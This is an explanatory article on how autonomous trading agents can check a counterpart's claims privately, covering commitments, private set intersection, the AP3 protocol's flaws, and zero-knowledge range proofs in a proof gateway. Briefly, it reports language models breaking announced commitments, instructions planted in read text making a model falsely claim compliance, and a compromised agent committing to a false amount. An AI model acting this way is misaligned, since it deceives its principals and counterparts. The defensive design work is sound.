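# Verifying a Counterpart's Intentions Privately Before Autonomous Agents Transact

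## What an agent needs to know about a counterpart, and why neither side wants to show it

Private verification is a group of techniques that let one software agent check facts about another before they make a deal, without either revealing its prices, data or strategy. The agents are programs, mostly built on large language models, that buy, sell and negotiate for a person or organisation, called the principal. An agent's counterpart is the agent on the other side of the proposed deal. Most of the techniques come from cryptography and hardware security, and are older than the agents.

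For example, a manufacturer needs 5,000 industrial sensors, and its agent may pay at most 12 euros each. A supplier's agent may accept no less than 10 euros. Each agent keeps its limit secret. Any price between the limits suits both companies, but the 2-euro gap is worth 10,000 euros over the whole order, and the price determines how they divide it. The buyer's agent must also send design files for an unreleased product to get a firm quotation, and the manufacturer does not want the supplier to pass them on.

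### How far agents already deal with agents

Agents have already bargained over real goods on behalf of both buyers and sellers. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week market among 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each employee about what they would sell or buy and at what prices, and each employee then got an agent with 100 dollars to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled in ordinary language, without a fixed protocol or employees' approval of any sale. They closed 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total, and the employees then met and handed over the goods.

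Anthropic also ran parallel copies of the market in which some people got a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more as seller and paid $2.45 less as buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. People with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair. However, the participants were colleagues in a friendly market, and nobody had to wonder who was behind the other agent.

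Commercial use has also begun. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in July that agents were already negotiating supplier contracts, a task close to the sensor purchase. In June, Mastercard launched a service for payments among agents with more than 30 partners, according to *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (PYMNTS, 2026). *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a later Mastercard demonstration in which a snack maker gives her agent 400 dollars to run an advertising campaign. The agent uses the money to buy images, music, a script and the advertising itself.

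The volume of this trade is harder to establish. The most visible channel is x402, a protocol that builds payment into an ordinary web request. A server answers the request with a price, the buyer's software signs a payment in a digital token pegged to the dollar, and an intermediary called a facilitator records the payment on a blockchain. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports the analytics firm Chainalysis's count of x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that grew out of the exchange Coinbase. The running total rose from roughly 1,500 in mid-2025 to over 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. Over 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents.

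Most of that count is not trade between independent parties. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 136.7 million payments on Base, worth 44.1 million dollars, over the 280 days to 23 June 2026. In 21.2% of them, the payer and payee were the same wallet or the money moved in a closed loop. Another 63.8% stayed inside a cluster of linked wallets. The value that moved between independent parties was between 187,861 dollars and 20.3 million dollars. Facilitators pay the blockchain fees, so inflating the count costs an operator almost nothing.

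Hodge (2026) tried to separate agents from ordinary scripts in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs. After removing self-payments and other suspicious flows on three blockchains, Hodge judged that 0.6% to 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million, or up to about $1.9 million since May 2025, looked like the work of agents. The test counts a wallet that keeps paying one fixed price as a script, so it may miss agents with a single job.

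So agents do transact with one another, at a small scale and mostly for tiny sums. The measurements are loose because a script and an agent leave the same record, and nothing in the record shows who controls a wallet. A supplier's agent that receives an order from an unknown wallet has no more information than these researchers did.

### Five questions about a counterpart

People in the payments industry tend to describe the problem as one of identity and permission. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, says an agent needs a verifiable identity, a defined scope of authorisation, and a trail back to a person who can withdraw that authority. A merchant who wants to know whether a card payment will be reversed may need little else. The manufacturer in the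 sensor purchase needs more, because it has a secret price to protect and files that the supplier could misuse long after the payment clears.

| Question | In the sensor purchase | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the counterpart? | Does this agent belong to the supplier it names? | Digital signatures, verifiable credentials |
| What did its principal authorise? | May it sell 5,000 units at 10.50 euros? | Signed mandates |
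| Do the terms fit? | Is the floor below the ceiling? | Private set intersection, zero-knowledge proofs, sealed negotiation |
| Which program does it run? | Will the program that the buyer's engineers reviewed receive the files? | Remote attestation |
| What will it do? | Will it keep the files to itself? | Commitment to a hidden rule, enforcement at the moment of action |

A verifiable credential is a digitally signed claim about its holder that others can check without contacting the issuer, and a mandate is a signed record of what a principal has authorised an agent to do. Private set intersection lets two parties learn which items their lists share, such as acceptable delivery dates. It usually also reveals the sizes of the lists, but nothing else about them. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Sealed negotiation takes place in an enclave,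 an area of a computer isolated by the hardware so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter it. Remote attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware or its operator, that identifies the program loaded into the enclave.

Only the last row of the table concerns intention, meaning what an agent will actually try to do, not what it says it will do. The other rows concern a key, a signed permission, a number and a program. These already exist when the check takes place, so evidence about them can exist too. The supplier's agent could pass all those checks truthfully and still sell the design files a week later.

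The techniques in the last row do not reveal intention either. Committing to a rule stops an agent from changing the rule later, and enforcement prevents the agent from breaking it, whatever it intends.

If an agent runs a short program with fixed rules, knowing the program is nearly enough to predict what the agent will do, because a reviewer can read the code and work out its response to each input. A language model's behaviour is much harder to predict from its code and billions of numerical parameters, so even someone who is certain which model an agent runs remains quite uncertain about how it will act.

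Identity helps more indirectly. A manufacturer can sue a supplier it can name, or at least stop buying from it. But this depends on records that are still sparse. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 386,665 agent identities in a public blockchain registry in August 2026. The network with 61.6% of those identities held only 2.2% of the feedback left about agents, or roughly one entry for every twenty identities. Hodge points out that claims in such registries to own a particular agent are also voluntary and unverified.

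### Why neither side simply tells the other

If the buyer's agent states its ceiling and the supplier's agent believes it, the supplier's agent has no reason to accept less than about 12 euros. The manufacturer then pays 1 euro more per sensor than it would at a price halfway between floor and ceiling, or 5,000 euros more in all. The supplier likewise risks a worse price if it reveals its floor. The floor is also a good clue to its production costs, which competitors and other customers would like to know. The agent asking for the quotation may even belong to a competitor that doesn't intend to buy anything.

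Disclosure does not always cause visible harm. In one of the markets Anthropic ran, a buyer's agent said it could spend up to $100 on a bicycle. The seller's agent offered a worn folding bike at $75, and they settled on $65. But one sale among colleagues is weak evidence about corporate procurement, and Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive.

Design files raise a different problem because the manufacturer cannot take back what the supplier has learned from them. The supplier can decline the order and keep a copy of the files while claiming to have deleted them. Economists call the general problem the disclosure paradox. A buyer cannot judge information without seeing it, and no longer needs to pay for it after seeing it.

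Openness is harder to defend because it often fails to give the other side good evidence. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make and go back on without penalty. Suppose the supplier's agent says that it cannot go below 11.50 euros. A supplier whose true floor is 11.50 would say this, but so would a supplier whose floor is 10 and who hopes for a better price. The buyer's agent therefore learns very little from the statement.

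A promise, meaning a statement about future action that nothing yet enforces, has the same weakness. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the best payoff an agent could get by choosing freely minus the payoff from keeping its word, assuming that everyone else does as they announced. If the difference is above zero, the agent gains by breaking the promise.

In an example with invented figures, the supplier earns 5,000 euros above its floor by selling the sensors at 11 euros each, and a rival of the manufacturer would pay it 3,000 euros for the design files. If nobody would find out, breaking its promise not to leak the files raises the supplier's gain from 5,000 to 8,000 euros. If the supplier posts a deposit of 4,000 euros, it forfeits that money when the manufacturer proves a leak. When the manufacturer can always prove a leak, leaking leaves the supplier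 with only 4,000 euros, so it does better by keeping its promise. When the manufacturer can prove fewer than three in four leaks, the expected loss is under 3,000 euros and leaking is profitable again. The deposit therefore makes the promise credible only if leaks are likely enough to be detected and proved.

Cheap talk can still be useful where interests coincide. If the supplier's agent says that the truck will arrive at the north gate, the manufacturer can believe it, because both companies lose time if the truck goes elsewhere. Cheap talk is unreliable only on subjects where one side gains by misleading the other, which in a negotiation include price, quality and the later use of information. The problem remains when the speaker is a machine. Shi and colleagues found that language models departed from publicly announced actions in more than half of their test scenarios.

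### The cryptographic building blocks

Cryptography offers a way to give evidence without disclosing the information behind it. Most of the techniques in the table rest on a few basic tools. The simplest is the hash function, which turns an input of any length, such as a price or a folder of design files, into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, or to work backwards from a hash to an input that is hard to guess. If the manufacturer records the hash of its design files before sending them, it can later show that a given set of files is exactly the one it sent, because changing a single character would change the hash.

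A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public one. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. If somebody alters the message afterwards, the check fails. Every x402 payment contains such a signature. As Ling and colleagues explain, the payer signs an authorisation for the transfer, and the facilitator can relay it. The signature shows that the holder of a certain key agreed to a certain payment. It does not show who holds the key, and one operator may control thousands of keys.

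A cryptographic commitment is a short string that fixes a hidden value. Its owner can later reveal the value or prove something about it, but cannot change it. Sealed bids are the standard example. Suppose two suppliers compete for the sensor order, and one wants to bid 10.80 euros. If it sent its bid openly, the rival could offer 10.79.

Sending only the hash of the bid would not help much, because there are few plausible prices. Between 0 and 100 euros there are about 10,000 amounts in whole cents, and a computer can hash them all in a fraction of a second and look for the match. The supplier's agent therefore picks a long random number *r*, joins it to the bid *v*, and sends the hash of the two together:

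*c* = *H*(*v*, *r*)

The rival does the same with its own bid. After the deadline, each supplier reveals its *v* and *r*. The manufacturer's agent then recomputes each hash and compares it with the string it received earlier.

The scheme must be both hiding and binding. Hiding means that *c* reveals nothing useful about the bid before the opening, which the random number ensures. Binding means that the supplier cannot later find a different bid and random number that give the same *c*, so it cannot lower its price after seeing the rival's. No such scheme can guarantee both properties against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If *c* contained no information about the bid, then for every other possible bid, some random number would give the same *c*, and an unlimited opponent could find it. In practice, at least one of the properties depends on a calculation that would take any real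 computer too long.

A commitment does not show that 10.80 euros is a sensible price or that the supplier will deliver at that price. A bidder that loses or regrets its bid can also refuse to open the commitment, so an organiser may ask for a deposit.

The protection any of these protocols gives depends on how the other side behaves while it runs. Cryptographers distinguish between semi-honest and malicious parties. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should. For example, the supplier's agent might send every message correctly, but save everything it receives and study it for hints about the buyer's ceiling. A malicious party may do anything. It could send malformed messages to see how the buyer's agent reacts, or break off as soon as it has its own answer and leave the buyer without one.

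Protocols that are safe only against semi-honest parties generally need fewer computing resources, and they suit companies that already have a contract and a reputation to lose. Two agents that have never met are safer assuming that the other may be malicious. But even a protocol secure against malicious parties cannot by itself ensure that the inputs are true, which matters for everything an agent might want to check. It forces the supplier's agent to compute correctly with whatever floor it enters, but it cannot stop the agent from entering 11.50 when the true figure is 10.

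## Comparing private lists of terms: private set intersection

The manufacturer and the supplier have to agree on more than price. Each has a list of delivery weeks, payment periods and shipping arrangements that it can accept. The supplier's agent would rather not show its list, because a buyer who sees "payment within 90 days" on it will ask for 90 days. Private set intersection (PSI) lets the two agents find the terms that are on both lists without revealing the others.

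### Why hashing the lists is not enough

Hashing every item and comparing the hashes would not keep the lists private, because conditions of sale are as easy to guess as the prices in a sealed bid. If each item combines one of 52 delivery weeks, one of 6 payment periods and one of the 11 standard shipping terms known as Incoterms, there are only 3,432 possible items, and the buyer's agent can hash them all and look for matches.

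The random number that protected the sealed bid doesn't help here. The agents can recognise a shared item only if they both compute the same hash for it, so they would have to use the same random number. Each agent could then include that number when hashing its guesses.

Diffie-Hellman PSI uses two secret numbers instead, one held by each agent. The agents can compare items only after applying both secrets to them, so neither can test guesses alone.

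### The Diffie-Hellman protocol step by step

The method takes its name from Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who in 1976 published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key. It uses arithmetic modulo a prime number *p*, which keeps only the remainder after division by *p*. Modulo 23, for example, 27 becomes 4. Raising a number to a power is quick in this arithmetic, even when the numbers have hundreds of digits. If *p* is large and well chosen, today's computers have no practical way to work back from the result to the exponent. The order of two exponents also makes no difference. For a hash *h* and secret exponents *a* and *b*:

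(*h*^*a*)^*b* = (*h*^*b*)^*a* = *h*^(*ab*) (mod *p*)

Take *p* = 23. The manufacturer's agent, A, has two items, which hash to 2 and 3. The supplier's agent, B, has two items, which hash to 3 and 13. A's secret exponent is 3 and B's is 5.

1. A raises its hashes to the power 3 and sends B the results, 8 and 4. B raises its own hashes to the power 5 and sends A the results, 13 and 4.
2. B raises A's numbers to the power 5, which gives 16 and 12, and returns them in the same order.
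3. A raises B's numbers to the power 3, which gives 12 and 18.
4. A compares the two pairs. The number 12 is in both, and it came second in B's reply, so A's second item is on B's list.

| Item | Hash | After its owner's exponent | After both exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's first | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| A's second | 3 | 4 | **12** |
| B's first | 3 | 13 | **12** |
| B's second | 13 | 4 | 18 |

Both agents send a 4 in the first step, but this is a coincidence. A's 4 comes from the hash 3 and B's from the hash 13. A match is meaningful only after both agents have applied their exponents to each number.

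A is left with an 18 that matches nothing. It knows that B has a second item, but would need B's exponent to find out what it is. Modulo 23, A could quickly try every exponent, but real systems use groups of numbers, or of points on a curve, so large that trying every exponent is infeasible. A can still test a guess by putting it on its own list, but it needs B's cooperation for every guess.

So far only A knows the result. For B to learn it, A must send back 12 and 18, and B has to trust A to do so.

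Comparing lists of this kind requires negligible computation and data exchange. With 100 items on each side and 32 bytes per number, the agents exchange 9,600 bytes if only A learns the result. They perform 400 exponentiations, and an ordinary processor can do thousands of those per second.

The basic protocol assumes semi-honest parties, and protecting against malicious ones takes longer. *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection from Intersection-Gated Oblivious Pseudorandom Function* (2026) measures the difference for groups of four and ten parties. On the faster of two test networks, the version that resists malicious parties took about three times as long as the semi-honest one. An older protocol with the same protection ran 14 to 21 times faster than the new one, but it sent 2.0 to 4.3 times as much data in a test with 262,144 items per party. Either protocol is practical for two agents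 with a hundred conditions each.

### Choosing what the result reveals

The overlap itself can reveal too much. Suppose the buyer's agent lists every price it would pay, in whole cents from 0 to 12 euros, and the supplier's agent lists every price it would accept, from 10 to 20 euros. The overlap runs from 10 to 12 euros. An agent that sees it learns the other side's exact limit, which both companies wanted to avoid.

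The length of the list also reveals information. The buyer's list has 1,201 prices, so anyone who assumes it starts at zero can work out where it ends. Agents can hide the true length by adding dummy items. *Tracking the Invisible* (2020), a design for private contact tracing, notes that the other side then learns only an upper bound on the length.

One variant reveals only the size of the overlap. In the Diffie-Hellman protocol, B can shuffle A's numbers before returning them, so that A can count the matches but cannot tell which items they belong to. A buyer could use this to learn how many of 40 required components a supplier stocks. The variant is unsuitable for prices, because the buyer's agent would learn that 201 prices match, count down from its own ceiling and arrive at 10 euros again.

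For prices, the agents need a protocol that computes something from the overlap between their lists and reveals only the answer. *Private Set Intersection (PSI) and other Private Set Operations (PSO)*, an overview from NIST, the US standards institute, includes several such protocols. Here, the agents need to learn only whether the two lists overlap at all. If they don't, both companies avoid a pointless negotiation; otherwise, they still have to bargain over the 2 euros. An agent that can repeat the query with different lists may still find the other's price limit.

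The protocol could also output a total. The manufacturer could enter the parts it needs, the supplier could enter its price list, and the protocol would return the combined price of the parts on both lists. But if only one part matches, the total is that part's price. *Private set intersection (PSI)*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warns of the same problem with personal records. It recommends that the parties agree on a minimum overlap and have the protocol stop if the actual overlap is likely to be smaller.

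All these variants find only exact matches. Suppose the manufacturer asks for delivery on day 80 with 30 days to pay, and the supplier offers day 83 with 35 days. The hashes differ, so the agents miss a deal they could probably have made. Fuzzy PSI treats each offer as a point and finds pairs within a chosen distance. Measured by the larger difference, these offers are 5 days apart, so they match if the agents allow a distance of 5.

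In *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF*, Yang, Hao and colleagues (2026) match nearby points in two phases. The first gives every point an identifier so that two nearby points always get the same one. Some distant points may also share an identifier, so the second phase checks the actual distance, but only for pairs whose identifiers match, which saves the agents from comparing every pair. The protocols ran 9 to 145 times faster than two recent alternatives and sent 3 to 19 times less data.

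Fuzzy PSI has three drawbacks for negotiators. First, the receiving agent learns the sender's exact offer whenever it is close enough to one of its own, so the manufacturer would see day 83 and 35 days. Second, the protocol requires each item on a list to have at least one dimension in which it is far from every other item. A supplier that offers delivery on day 80 or day 100, each with 30 or 60 days to pay, has four items. Each shares its delivery day with one other item and its payment period with another, so the list does not meet the requirement. Third, fuzzy PSI only measures distances between numbers. To recognise that two differently worded clauses mean the same thing, the agents would need something like a language model that they both trust.

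### AP3: private set intersection for agents

The Agent Privacy-Preserving Protocol, or AP3, brings PSI to software agents. The company Silence Laboratories built it as an extension of Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol through which agents of different companies exchange messages. Silence Laboratories' *Private Set Intersection Tutorial* demonstrates it with a company that wants to hire a courier and a second company that keeps a blacklist of couriers. The exchange goes like this:

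1. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that describes what it can do. For AP3 the card also states the agent's role (initiator or receiver), the operations it supports and what kind of data it has.
2. A third agent, the host, reads both cards and calculates a compatibility score out of 100.
3. The hiring company's agent sends an "intent directive", which names the operation and the participants and expires after an hour. The other agent checks it.
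4. The agents run PSI in two rounds. The hiring company's agent sends a message that it builds from a hash of the courier's details. The other agent hashes every entry on the blacklist, does its part of the computation and replies.
5. The blacklist owner's agent sends a "result directive" with the encrypted result, and the hiring company's agent reports a match or no match.

The description of the data in the first step is misleadingly called a "commitment". The agent itself fills in the type of list, the number of entries and how often the owner updates it, then signs these details. A cryptographic commitment would fix the contents of the list, but this one fixes only the description. The intent directive does contain a hash, but Silence Laboratories' *A2A Extension* describes it as a hash of the "data commitment", meaning the same description. The owner could therefore replace every name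 on the blacklist with another without changing the hash.

A good score also doesn't show that the description is true. In Silence Laboratories' *Commitments*, the sample code awards 50 points for having enough entries, up to 30 for fresh data and 15 for a manageable file size. An agent with an empty list could claim 10,000 entries and real-time updates and get 95 points, the highest score the code can give. The signature would only show whose key signed the claim. An honest description reveals the list's length to everyone who reads the card, and for a list of prices that may be enough to reveal the limit.

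The tutorial's sample code, as of December 2025, also exposes the query. The result directive has readable text fields for the courier's details and the outcome. The blacklist owner's agent writes this message, and it can fill in those fields only if it knows whom the other company asked about. Encrypting the result in the same message therefore achieves very little. Silence Laboratories' *Secure Dot Product Tutorial* has the same flaw. In its example, a supplier's message includes the manufacturer's quality threshold, one of the values the protocol is supposed to hide.

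An older demonstration, Silence Laboratories' *Adding Privacy Preserving Computations capabilities to MCPs*, has worse leaks. The server with the private list has a web address that returns the complete list to anyone who requests it. The querying party also supplies the seed for the server's random numbers. If the server derives its secret exponent from that seed, the querying party can recompute the exponent and test guesses as easily as with plain hashes. These are teaching examples, but developers often start from such code.

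The current code works differently. Silence Laboratories' *Agent Privacy-Preserving Protocol* describes version 1.2.3, the newest release as of 1 December 2026. Silence Laboratories' *ap3-functions* documents the PSI component, in a version from May 2026, as using four messages instead of two rounds. The initiator first commits to a random number, and the receiver replies with a random number of its own. The initiator opens its commitment and sends the PSI message, and the receiver returns the result. The two random numbers determine the session's identifier, so neither agent can choose it alone. As documented, the details of the query go only into the PSI message, and none of the four messages contains them in readable form. The exchange uses a real cryptographic commitment, but it covers a random number, not the list.

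Result directives also have fields for proofs that the receiver computed correctly. In version 1.1.1 these fields held only placeholders, so an initiator learned nothing about the computation by checking them. Silence Laboratories' *Agent Privacy-Preserving Protocol* for that release describes them as "not cryptographic proofs yet".

AP3 currently does less than some accounts suggest. *Silence Laboratories wins Accenture Tech Next Challenge 2026* (Pande, 2026) describes a system that turns a company's own business logic into private computations, which both sides must approve before they run. However, PSI is still the only operation in version 1.2.3 of the package. The project's plan at the Linux Foundation, *Agent Privacy Preserving Protocol (AP3)* (LF Decentralized Trust Labs), leaves overlap sizes, threshold checks and private pricing to a second phase, and formal verification to a third.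 The manufacturer's agent could use AP3 today to check whether a particular condition is on the supplier's list, but AP3 has no ready-made way to check whether the floor is below the ceiling.

### Lists that are not true

The main limit of PSI, even when the code is correct, is that the protocol compares whatever lists the agents enter, and an agent can enter terms that it does not hold. The supplier's agent could list all 52 delivery weeks and learn every week that suits the manufacturer. It could also enter week 12 because the manufacturer probably wants it, and win the order despite having no free capacity that week.

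A party can also cheat by leaving items out of its list. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) describes a user, Alice, who checks whether a credential is on a server's list of compromised credentials. A malicious server can swap in a list that contains no match, and Alice then concludes that the credential is safe. The paper presents Argos, a system that uses hardware to prove that a server carried out a computation correctly. Such a proof does not help Alice, because the server did correctly compute the overlap using the wrong list.

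Security against malicious parties does not solve this problem, just as it could not stop the supplier's agent from entering a false floor. *Faster Secure Comparisons with Offline Phase for Efficient Private Set Intersection* (2022) points out that a party that substitutes its input in PSI can also learn part of the other side's list.

The usual remedy is a signature from someone both sides trust. In authorised PSI, an authority signs each of an agent's items beforehand. The agent enters the signatures along with the items, and an item without a valid signature cannot produce a match. The original version checks only one side's list. *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (2025) extends the check to all participants' lists, using Merkle trees. A Merkle tree hashes each item in a list, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. Changing any item changes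 that last hash, so one signature on it protects the whole list. For a list of 1,024 items, ten further hashes are enough to show that an item belongs to it.

How much a signature helps depends on the item being signed. Suppose the manufacturer requires sensors that have passed a waterproofing test. The laboratory that tested them can sign the result, so the supplier's agent cannot invent a test. But if the laboratory signs each result separately, the agent can still leave out an unfavourable one. Signing the complete list makes this harder, if the protocol also checks that the agent entered the complete list. A signed result can also go out of date, for instance if the supplier changes the design after the test. And whoever signs an item sees it, which is harmless for test results but not for a company's negotiating terms.

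Only the supplier knows how much capacity it has, so no laboratory can vouch for the delivery weeks, and the supplier has to sign the list itself. Its signature doesn't prove that the list is true, but it can make a false entry expensive if the companies agree that a signed match counts as a binding offer. A supplier that signs all 52 weeks may then have to deliver in any of them. The manufacturer relies on a court or a deposit to enforce the offer, with the signature as evidence.

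A cryptographic commitment can help prove that a party is using the same list with different counterparts. In NIST's example, an application requires Alice to prove that the set she uses with Bob is the same one she used earlier with Cai. Under this rule, a supplier could not enter one list for the manufacturer and a different one for the manufacturer's rival, though it could still enter the same false list for both.

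## Proving a fact about a hidden number: zero-knowledge proofs

Private set intersection compares lists, but many questions about a counterpart concern a single number. Suppose the agents in the sensor purchase are close to agreeing on 10.50 euros per sensor. Before the supplier reserves capacity, its agent wants to know whether the manufacturer has authorised the buyer's agent to spend 52,500 euros. The limit is 60,000 euros, and if the buyer's agent reveals that, the supplier learns that the manufacturer would pay 12 euros per sensor. A zero-knowledge proof lets the buyer's agent show that its limit is at least 52,500 euros without revealing the limit.

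### What a zero-knowledge proof guarantees

The buyer's agent is the prover, and the supplier's agent is the verifier. Both know the statement, "the limit is at least 52,500 euros". Only the prover knows the witness, the secret information that makes the statement true.

A proof system must be complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Completeness means an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means even a dishonest prover cannot convince the verifier of a false one. Both definitions allow a negligible probability of failure. Zero-knowledge means the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

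Cryptographers define "learns nothing" precisely by using a simulator, as *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) does. For every verifier, there must be a program, the simulator, that is given the statement but not the witness and still produces exchanges that no efficient test can distinguish from real ones. If the supplier's agent could have written the whole exchange by itself, it cannot have learned anything about the limit from that exchange.

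### A Schnorr proof with small numbers

Claus Schnorr's identification protocol illustrates all three properties. The prover convinces the verifier that it knows a secret exponent without revealing it. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) gives an example modulo 23, the modulus also used in the private set intersection example. Since 2^11 leaves a remainder of 1, the powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps, so the agents can calculate with exponents modulo 11. The prover's secret is *x* = 7, and it has published *y* = 2^7 mod 23 = 13.

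1. The prover picks a random number *w* = 3 and sends *a* = 2^3 = 8.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge, *e* = 5.
3. The prover replies with *z* = *w* + *ex* = 3 + 35 = 38, which is 5 modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks that 2^*z* = *a* · *y*^*e*. The left side is 2^5 = 32, which is 9 modulo 23. On the right, 13^5 is 4, and 8 · 4 = 32 is also 9.

An honest prover always passes, because 2^(*w* + *ex*) is the same as 2^*w* · (2^*x*)^*e*.

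A prover that doesn't know *x* can prepare for one challenge, but not for two. Suppose it could also answer *e* = 6 after sending the same *a*. The correct answer would be 3 + 42 = 45, or 1 modulo 11. Subtracting the first answer from the second gives 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11, the secret *x*. Anyone who can answer both challenges can therefore calculate *x*. A prover that doesn't know *x* has to guess the challenge in advance, and in this example it has one chance in eleven of being right. Real systems have so many possible challenges that a guess is almost certain to fail.

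The exchange also reveals nothing about *x*, because anyone can forge one without knowing *x*. They can choose *e* = 3 and *z* = 4 first, then solve for *a* = 9, and these numbers pass the check in step 4. A real exchange is convincing only because the prover had to send *a* before it knew *e*.

It is usually best for an agent to send a proof in one message. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir removed the need for the verifier to send a challenge by having the prover calculate *e* itself, as a hash of the statement and *a*. The prover cannot pick a convenient *e* and then solve for *a*, because a different *a* would change the hash. The prover can also include other information in the hash, such as an order number, so that the proof is valid only with that information.

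### Committing to a number and proving its range

A prover that wants to show something about a hidden number first has to commit to it. The hash commitment used for sealed bids is awkward for this, because hashing destroys any arithmetic relation between the numbers. A Pedersen commitment preserves it:

*C* = *vG* + *rH*

Here *v* is the hidden number and *r* is a random one. *G* and *H* are fixed points on an elliptic curve, where adding points replaces the earlier multiplication modulo 23. The multiple of *G* that equals *H* must be unknown to everyone. The commitment hides *v* perfectly, so it is binding only against a prover with limited computing power.

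The sum of two Pedersen commitments is a commitment to the sum of the hidden numbers. A verifier can therefore calculate with numbers it cannot see. Suppose *v* must not exceed a public cap. The verifier takes *C* and forms

cap·*G* − *C* = (cap − *v*)*G* − *rH*

This is a commitment to the difference *d* = cap − *v*. If *d* is zero or more, *v* is within the cap. The buyer's agent can use the same method to prove that its limit is at least 52,500. The supplier's agent subtracts 52,500·*G* from the commitment to the limit, and the buyer's agent proves that the number in the resulting commitment is not negative.

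It does this with a range proof, which shows that a committed number lies between 0 and 2^*n* − 1. The arithmetic wraps around at a number more than 70 digits long, so a difference of −1 becomes a huge positive number outside a range of, say, 32 bits. The cap check needs two range proofs, one for *d* and one for *v*. With only the proof for *d*, a prover could commit to *v* = −5, and the difference, cap + 5, would pass.

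One way to build a range proof is to write the number in binary and commit to each digit separately. If a digit is 0, its commitment is a multiple of *H*. If the digit is 1, the commitment minus *G* is a multiple of *H*. The prover knows the multiplier in one of these cases, so it makes a genuine Schnorr proof for that case and forges one for the other by choosing the challenge in advance and working backwards. It cannot forge both, because the two challenges must add up to a hash that it cannot control. The verifier sees two valid proofs and cannot tell which is forged. It then multiplies the digits' commitments by 1, 2, 4 and so on, and checks that the results add up to the commitment for the whole number.

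Gopalakrishna implemented this method in Python, where a proof for a 32-bit number took 749 milliseconds and was 28.3 kilobytes in size. Bulletproofs, a newer kind of range proof, are much smaller because doubling the number of bits adds only 64 bytes.

### A proof gateway for agents

Gopalakrishna's gateway lets agents exchange zero-knowledge proofs instead of sending the data or simply asserting that it complies with a policy. The main setting is a single company whose departments shouldn't see all of each other's data. Even there, a language model's assertion is weak evidence, because someone can plant instructions in the text it reads that make it claim compliance. A compromised agent can still falsely claim that an order is within its limit, but it cannot produce a valid proof of that claim.

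A governance team, not the agents, writes the predicates, which are the conditions the agents have to prove. The team gives each predicate a version number and signs it. The gateway checks the signature when the team publishes a predicate and again at every use. If agents could write their own predicates, a compromised agent could register a cap so high that every order passed.

When one agent asks another for a proof, the gateway issues a nonce (a random number used only once). It combines the nonce with the identities of both agents, the predicate and its version, a timestamp and a reference to the action, such as an order number. The prover includes all of this in the Fiat-Shamir hash. If an agent later attaches the proof to a different order, the verifier calculates a different challenge and the check fails. The gateway contains no language model. It logs each decision, and every log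 entry includes a hash of the previous one so that later changes are detectable.

In the main example, a trading agent tries to place an order of $7.35 million for a client with a cap of $10 million. A risk agent has to approve the order but does not need to know its size. The trading agent commits to 735,000,000 cents and proves that both this number and the remaining 265,000,000 cents under the cap fit into 32 bits. The risk agent receives an approval and a reference to the log entry. For an order of $12.5 million, the difference between the cap and the order is negative, and the software will not produce a proof.

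On one virtual processor, the Bulletproofs version took 6.2 milliseconds to prove and 1.0 millisecond to verify, with a proof of 608 bytes. Gopalakrishna reports these figures for a threshold check, but the benchmark covered a single range statement, and the cap check needs two. The cap check should therefore take about 12 milliseconds to prove and 2 to verify, which is still negligible beside the seconds a language model may need to write a reply. Combining both statements in one proof adds only 64 bytes.

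Gopalakrishna also attacked the system in eleven experiments, which included altering a proof, replaying it with another nonce or policy version, registering an unsigned predicate and editing the log. The system rejected or detected every manipulation. In one experiment, a malicious prover used 2 as a binary digit and failed in all 2,000 random attempts to forge the matching proof. In further tests, orders went through two common agent protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent, and the gateway refused any order without a valid proof.

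The experiments show that the code makes the intended checks. They provide little evidence of how hard forgery is, since 2,000 random attempts would almost certainly miss a flaw that works once in a million tries. Gopalakrishna calls the forgery test a sanity check and relies on the mathematical proofs for the underlying methods. The design also assumes nobody has compromised the gateway or the governance team's signing keys. The manufacturer and the supplier have no common governance team, so they would first have to agree on the predicate. Each could then run its own verifier.

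### Whether the committed number is the true one

A range proof shows that the number in the commitment lies within a given range. It does not show that this number matches the authoritative record, a property called source integrity. A compromised trading agent could place an order for 12.5 million dollars, commit to 7.35 million and produce a valid proof. The proof includes the order's reference number but does not mathematically link it to the true amount.

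Gopalakrishna prefers to run the proving software next to the database that holds the record. The agent then never handles the number, and the database signs the commitment. Alternatively, the database can give the agent the number and a signature covering both the number and the randomness in the commitment. This is easier to add to existing systems, but the agent sees the number.

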